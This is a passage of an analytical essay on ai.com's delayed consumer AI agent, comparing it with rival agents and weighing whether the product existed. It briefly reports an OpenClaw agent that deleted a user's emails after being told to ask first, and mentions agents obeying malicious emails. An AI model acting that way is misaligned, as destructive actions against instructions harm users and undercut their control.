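On 15 February, four days after the promised rollout, Willison could still only reserve a handle on ai.com. The company could have sent agents to a few hundred people while everyone else saw the same page as before. Jamey Tucker's analysis, which MEXC quoted, is also consistent with a small rollout. Tucker said the platform was "not fully live yet" and had no finished product that "most people" could use.

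The only hint of a working agent is in an International Business Times UK article about the launch, which cites a review by a site called AI Tool Discovery. The review reportedly described ai.com as a hosted version of OpenClaw that cut setup time from several hours to about 60 seconds and added security and a curated marketplace for skills. It would be important evidence if the reviewer had actually set up an agent, but the review itself has not been found, and most of what the article repeats from it could have come from the company's publicity. The 60-second figure, for example, is in ai.com's announcement. The marketplace is harder to explain this way, because the announcement listed agent marketplaces among the things ai.com was still exploring.

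The company then published very little. On 7 August its news page still had only one item, the 6 February announcement *ai.com Launches Autonomous AI Agents to Accelerate the Arrival of AGI*. The page had no notice that the rollout had begun and no apology for a delay. Prices for the paid tiers are not publicly known either.

The next public statement came on 30 September, when the crypto news site Cointelegraph reported that ai.com was still showing visitors a queue. A spokesperson told Cointelegraph that the company "continues building in stealth mode", which means working in secret, usually to keep competitors from learning about a product before it is ready. This is a strange description of a company that had advertised at the Super Bowl that February. The statement shows that the company had not publicly given up on ai.com, but it included no date and no reason for the delay.

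The homepage had changed little by 14 October. It showed the label "BETA", a start button, the mission statement from February about speeding up AGI, and an invitation to claim a username. No report of a launch between then and early December has been found.

### An agent "with its own computer"

In the description that search engines display for its October homepage, *AI Agents That Can Do Anything You Can*, ai.com claims that having its own computer will let the agent run any program and do "any task that you might do". The February announcement had not spelled out this promise.

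ai.com has not explained how this would work. In other products of this kind, the computer is normally a virtual machine, a section of a server that runs its own operating system and programs as if it were a separate computer. The software takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the language model. The model returns a request, such as a click at a certain point or some text to type, and the software carries it out and takes another picture. To move a dentist appointment, the agent could open the clinic's website, log in as the patient and click through the calendar.

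This would help with the access problem that one of the TBPN hosts had raised in February, because an agent that operates the ordinary website doesn't need a special connection from the service's owner. But every click can take another call to the model, and a misread screen can lead to a wrong click. The customer also has to be logged in on the agent's computer, so a break-in at ai.com could give the intruder access to those accounts.

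Website owners can also block agents. Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, in September, according to International Business Times' *Meta's Muse AI Agent Tops 3.4 Million Downloads and Hits No. 1* (2026). In November, United Airlines announced that it would ban agents from booking for customers. The airline's reasons included privacy and the risk of unwanted transactions, according to Dellinger's *The AI Agents Can't Find Anyone to Help Yet* (2026). United also said that passengers must confirm that their bags contain no banned items, such as explosives, and that letting software do this for them might break federal rules. ai.com therefore cannot guarantee by itself that its agent will do "any task that you might do", however good the agent is.

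### Crypto.com's year in AI

In March Marszalek's other company, Crypto.com, introduced an OpenClaw trading agent while people on ai.com's list were still waiting. Trading was also one of the uses that ai.com had promised for "soon", although its example was stocks. An exchange has an easier job than ai.com because it already runs the customer's trading account and doesn't need the cooperation of an email provider or a dating app.

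In February Crypto.com had obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. To pass, a company has to show an auditor that it has AI policies, names people responsible for them, assesses risks and reviews how well its controls work. The auditor examines how the company is run and does not test a product. A certified company can still release an agent that obeys a malicious email, though it should have a procedure for finding out and responding. The certificate was issued to Crypto.com and may not cover ai.com, since nobody has shown publicly that ai.com belongs to Crypto.com.

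Crypto.com also cut about 12% of its staff in March. Bitcoin had lost about half its value since October, and the company had also cut jobs when the market fell in 2022. The slump could therefore explain the cut on its own, even if software had not taken over any of the work and Marszalek was not moving money to ai.com. It is not known whether any of the people who left had worked on ai.com.

### What other companies released

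Marszalek told TBPN that people still had to be "really technical" to get value out of an agent, and he meant ai.com to be the company that changed this. Over the next eight months, other companies brought out much of what he had described:

| Product | Date in 2026 | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus | By the end of May | A hosted OpenClaw agent that takes minutes to set up |
| Coinbase for Agents | 11 June | A way for AI assistants to trade crypto and move money |
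| Meta's Muse | 8 September | A personal agent in a phone app |
| OpenAI's dots | 29 September | Agents that stay on and work through continuing tasks |

Klaus is the closest match to ai.com. Its page at Y Combinator, an investor in young startups, describes OpenClaw running in the cloud "with security and privacy built in". The customer doesn't have to run commands or arrange access to a language model. The agent comes with a browser, malware protection and its own email address, and it works through chat apps such as Slack and Telegram. By default it has no access to the customer's personal data. This prevents a new agent from doing damage such as deleting the customer's inbox, but also makes it less useful until the customer connects something. The description is the startup's own and isn't evidence of how secure Klaus is, but it shows that a small company was offering roughly what Marszalek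 had called a world first.

Coinbase, Crypto.com's larger rival, entered the market for financial agents in June with Coinbase for Agents, which lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money (Riley, 2026). The trading platforms Robinhood, Kraken and Bitget introduced trading agents during the year. Perplexity released a general agent called Computer, and OpenAI released one called ChatGPT Work. Anthropic gave Claude Cowork the ability to operate programs on a screen as a person would.

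Muse was the biggest success with consumers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) gives Muse's release date as 8 September and reports that it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. By 28 September people had downloaded it more than 3.4 million times, about eleven times the number of sign-ups ai.com got from the Super Bowl. Those who downloaded Muse had an agent to try, but downloads, like sign-ups, don't prove lasting use. International Business Times raised doubts about whether people would trust Muse and keep using it.

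OpenAI introduced dots the day before Cointelegraph published the "stealth mode" statement. *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) describes dots as agents that compete with Muse and complete ongoing tasks for users without waiting for instructions. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI says they can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems. Voice commands failed during the live demonstration. By the end of September, the companies of Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, two of the three men ai.com had joked about in its commercial, had introduced personal agents, while ai.com had not yet introduced one.

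It is less clear how much business ai.com lost by being late. According to Dellinger, Uber said that its drivers made 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that AI agents placed only 500 of the orders, or one in 640,000. That number is tiny, even though Uber may have missed some orders, because an agent that operates the ordinary app like a person can be hard to detect, and people use agents for many things besides ordering cars and food. If consumers were this slow to hand over their errands to agents, a late product still had time to find customers, though it would have to compete with much larger companies for them.

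### Advertised too early, or held back?

Willison's word "vaporware" implies that ai.com advertised a product it did not have. More charitably, ai.com may have had a working beta and held it back until the agent was safe and could serve hundreds of thousands of people.

Much of the evidence that the advertising came before the product is from Marszalek. He told TBPN that he bought the Super Bowl slot in May 2025, a month after the domain, when "the product didn't exist". He decided to use the slot for ai.com only a couple of weeks before the game, and his team made the commercial in that time. When the hosts asked what people should do first with the agent, due the next day, he did not suggest a particular task. He said that working out how to introduce people to the product was a big part of it, and that he expected a lot of experimentation.

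He could have used the slot to advertise Crypto.com's exchange or its prediction markets, where people bet on future events, but he chose ai.com. He explained to TBPN that he had not wanted to release the product until he felt it was ready for the user, which supports the idea that he had a working beta. He also said that "this is the moment to run an AI ad", which would have been true whether or not the agent worked. The rollout then did not happen on the promised day, so the timing of the AI boom probably influenced him more than the state of the product did.

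ai.com probably had a prototype that its own staff could use, so "vaporware" is too strong if it means that the company had built nothing. Marszalek said his team had worked on the agent for about eight months, and Mentat Forge had applied for a trademark covering hosted agents in November 2025, before OpenClaw existed. But such a prototype can be far from ready for strangers to connect safely to their email.

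The first argument that the delay was deliberate is that OpenClaw posed real dangers. Marszalek knew of them, because he spoke of "serious, serious issues" with the security of people's data before any rollout. On 23 February, twelve days after agents were due to go out, Willison quoted the user whose OpenClaw agent had deleted emails after being told to ask first. A company about to give a similar agent to 300,000 people with no technical training would have had good reason to pause.

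Cost is another reason to go slowly with a free product. If 300,000 agents each checked for new work every half hour, as OpenClaw does by default, they would make 14.4 million calls to a language model every day. At an illustrative one cent a call, that would cost $144,000 a day, or about $53 million a year, not counting users' requests. ai.com could cut the bill by checking less often or using a cheaper model, but the agent would then be less helpful or less secure.

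These reasons would have justified a delay, but they don't show that a working beta existed. If 1% of the people on the list had received one, there would have been 3,000 testers, and one of them would probably have posted a screenshot within ten months. A group of fifty who had promised to keep quiet could have escaped notice. ai.com is also not known to have given safety as the reason for the delay, which is odd because that explanation would have reflected well on a company that advertised its security. OpenAI, by contrast, said publicly the day before it introduced dots that it was holding back a new model because its researchers had raised security concerns.

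Other companies' releases also somewhat weaken the safety explanation. A startup was offering hosted OpenClaw by May, and Crypto.com introduced an OpenClaw trading agent in March. These companies may have accepted risks that ai.com would not, or reduced them by limiting what their agents could access. But ai.com could have limited its agent in the same way and released a modest version to the people on its waiting list.

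On this evidence, ai.com advertised its agent before it had a version that the public could use. Safety and cost may explain part of the wait after that, and competition may also have contributed. By September, Muse offered consumers a free agent that was easy to use, and OpenClaw had become simpler to install. A hosted copy of the February software would have had few advantages over them, so the team may have started again on a different design. The promise of an agent with its own computer would fit that explanation, but ai.com has not announced a change of plan.
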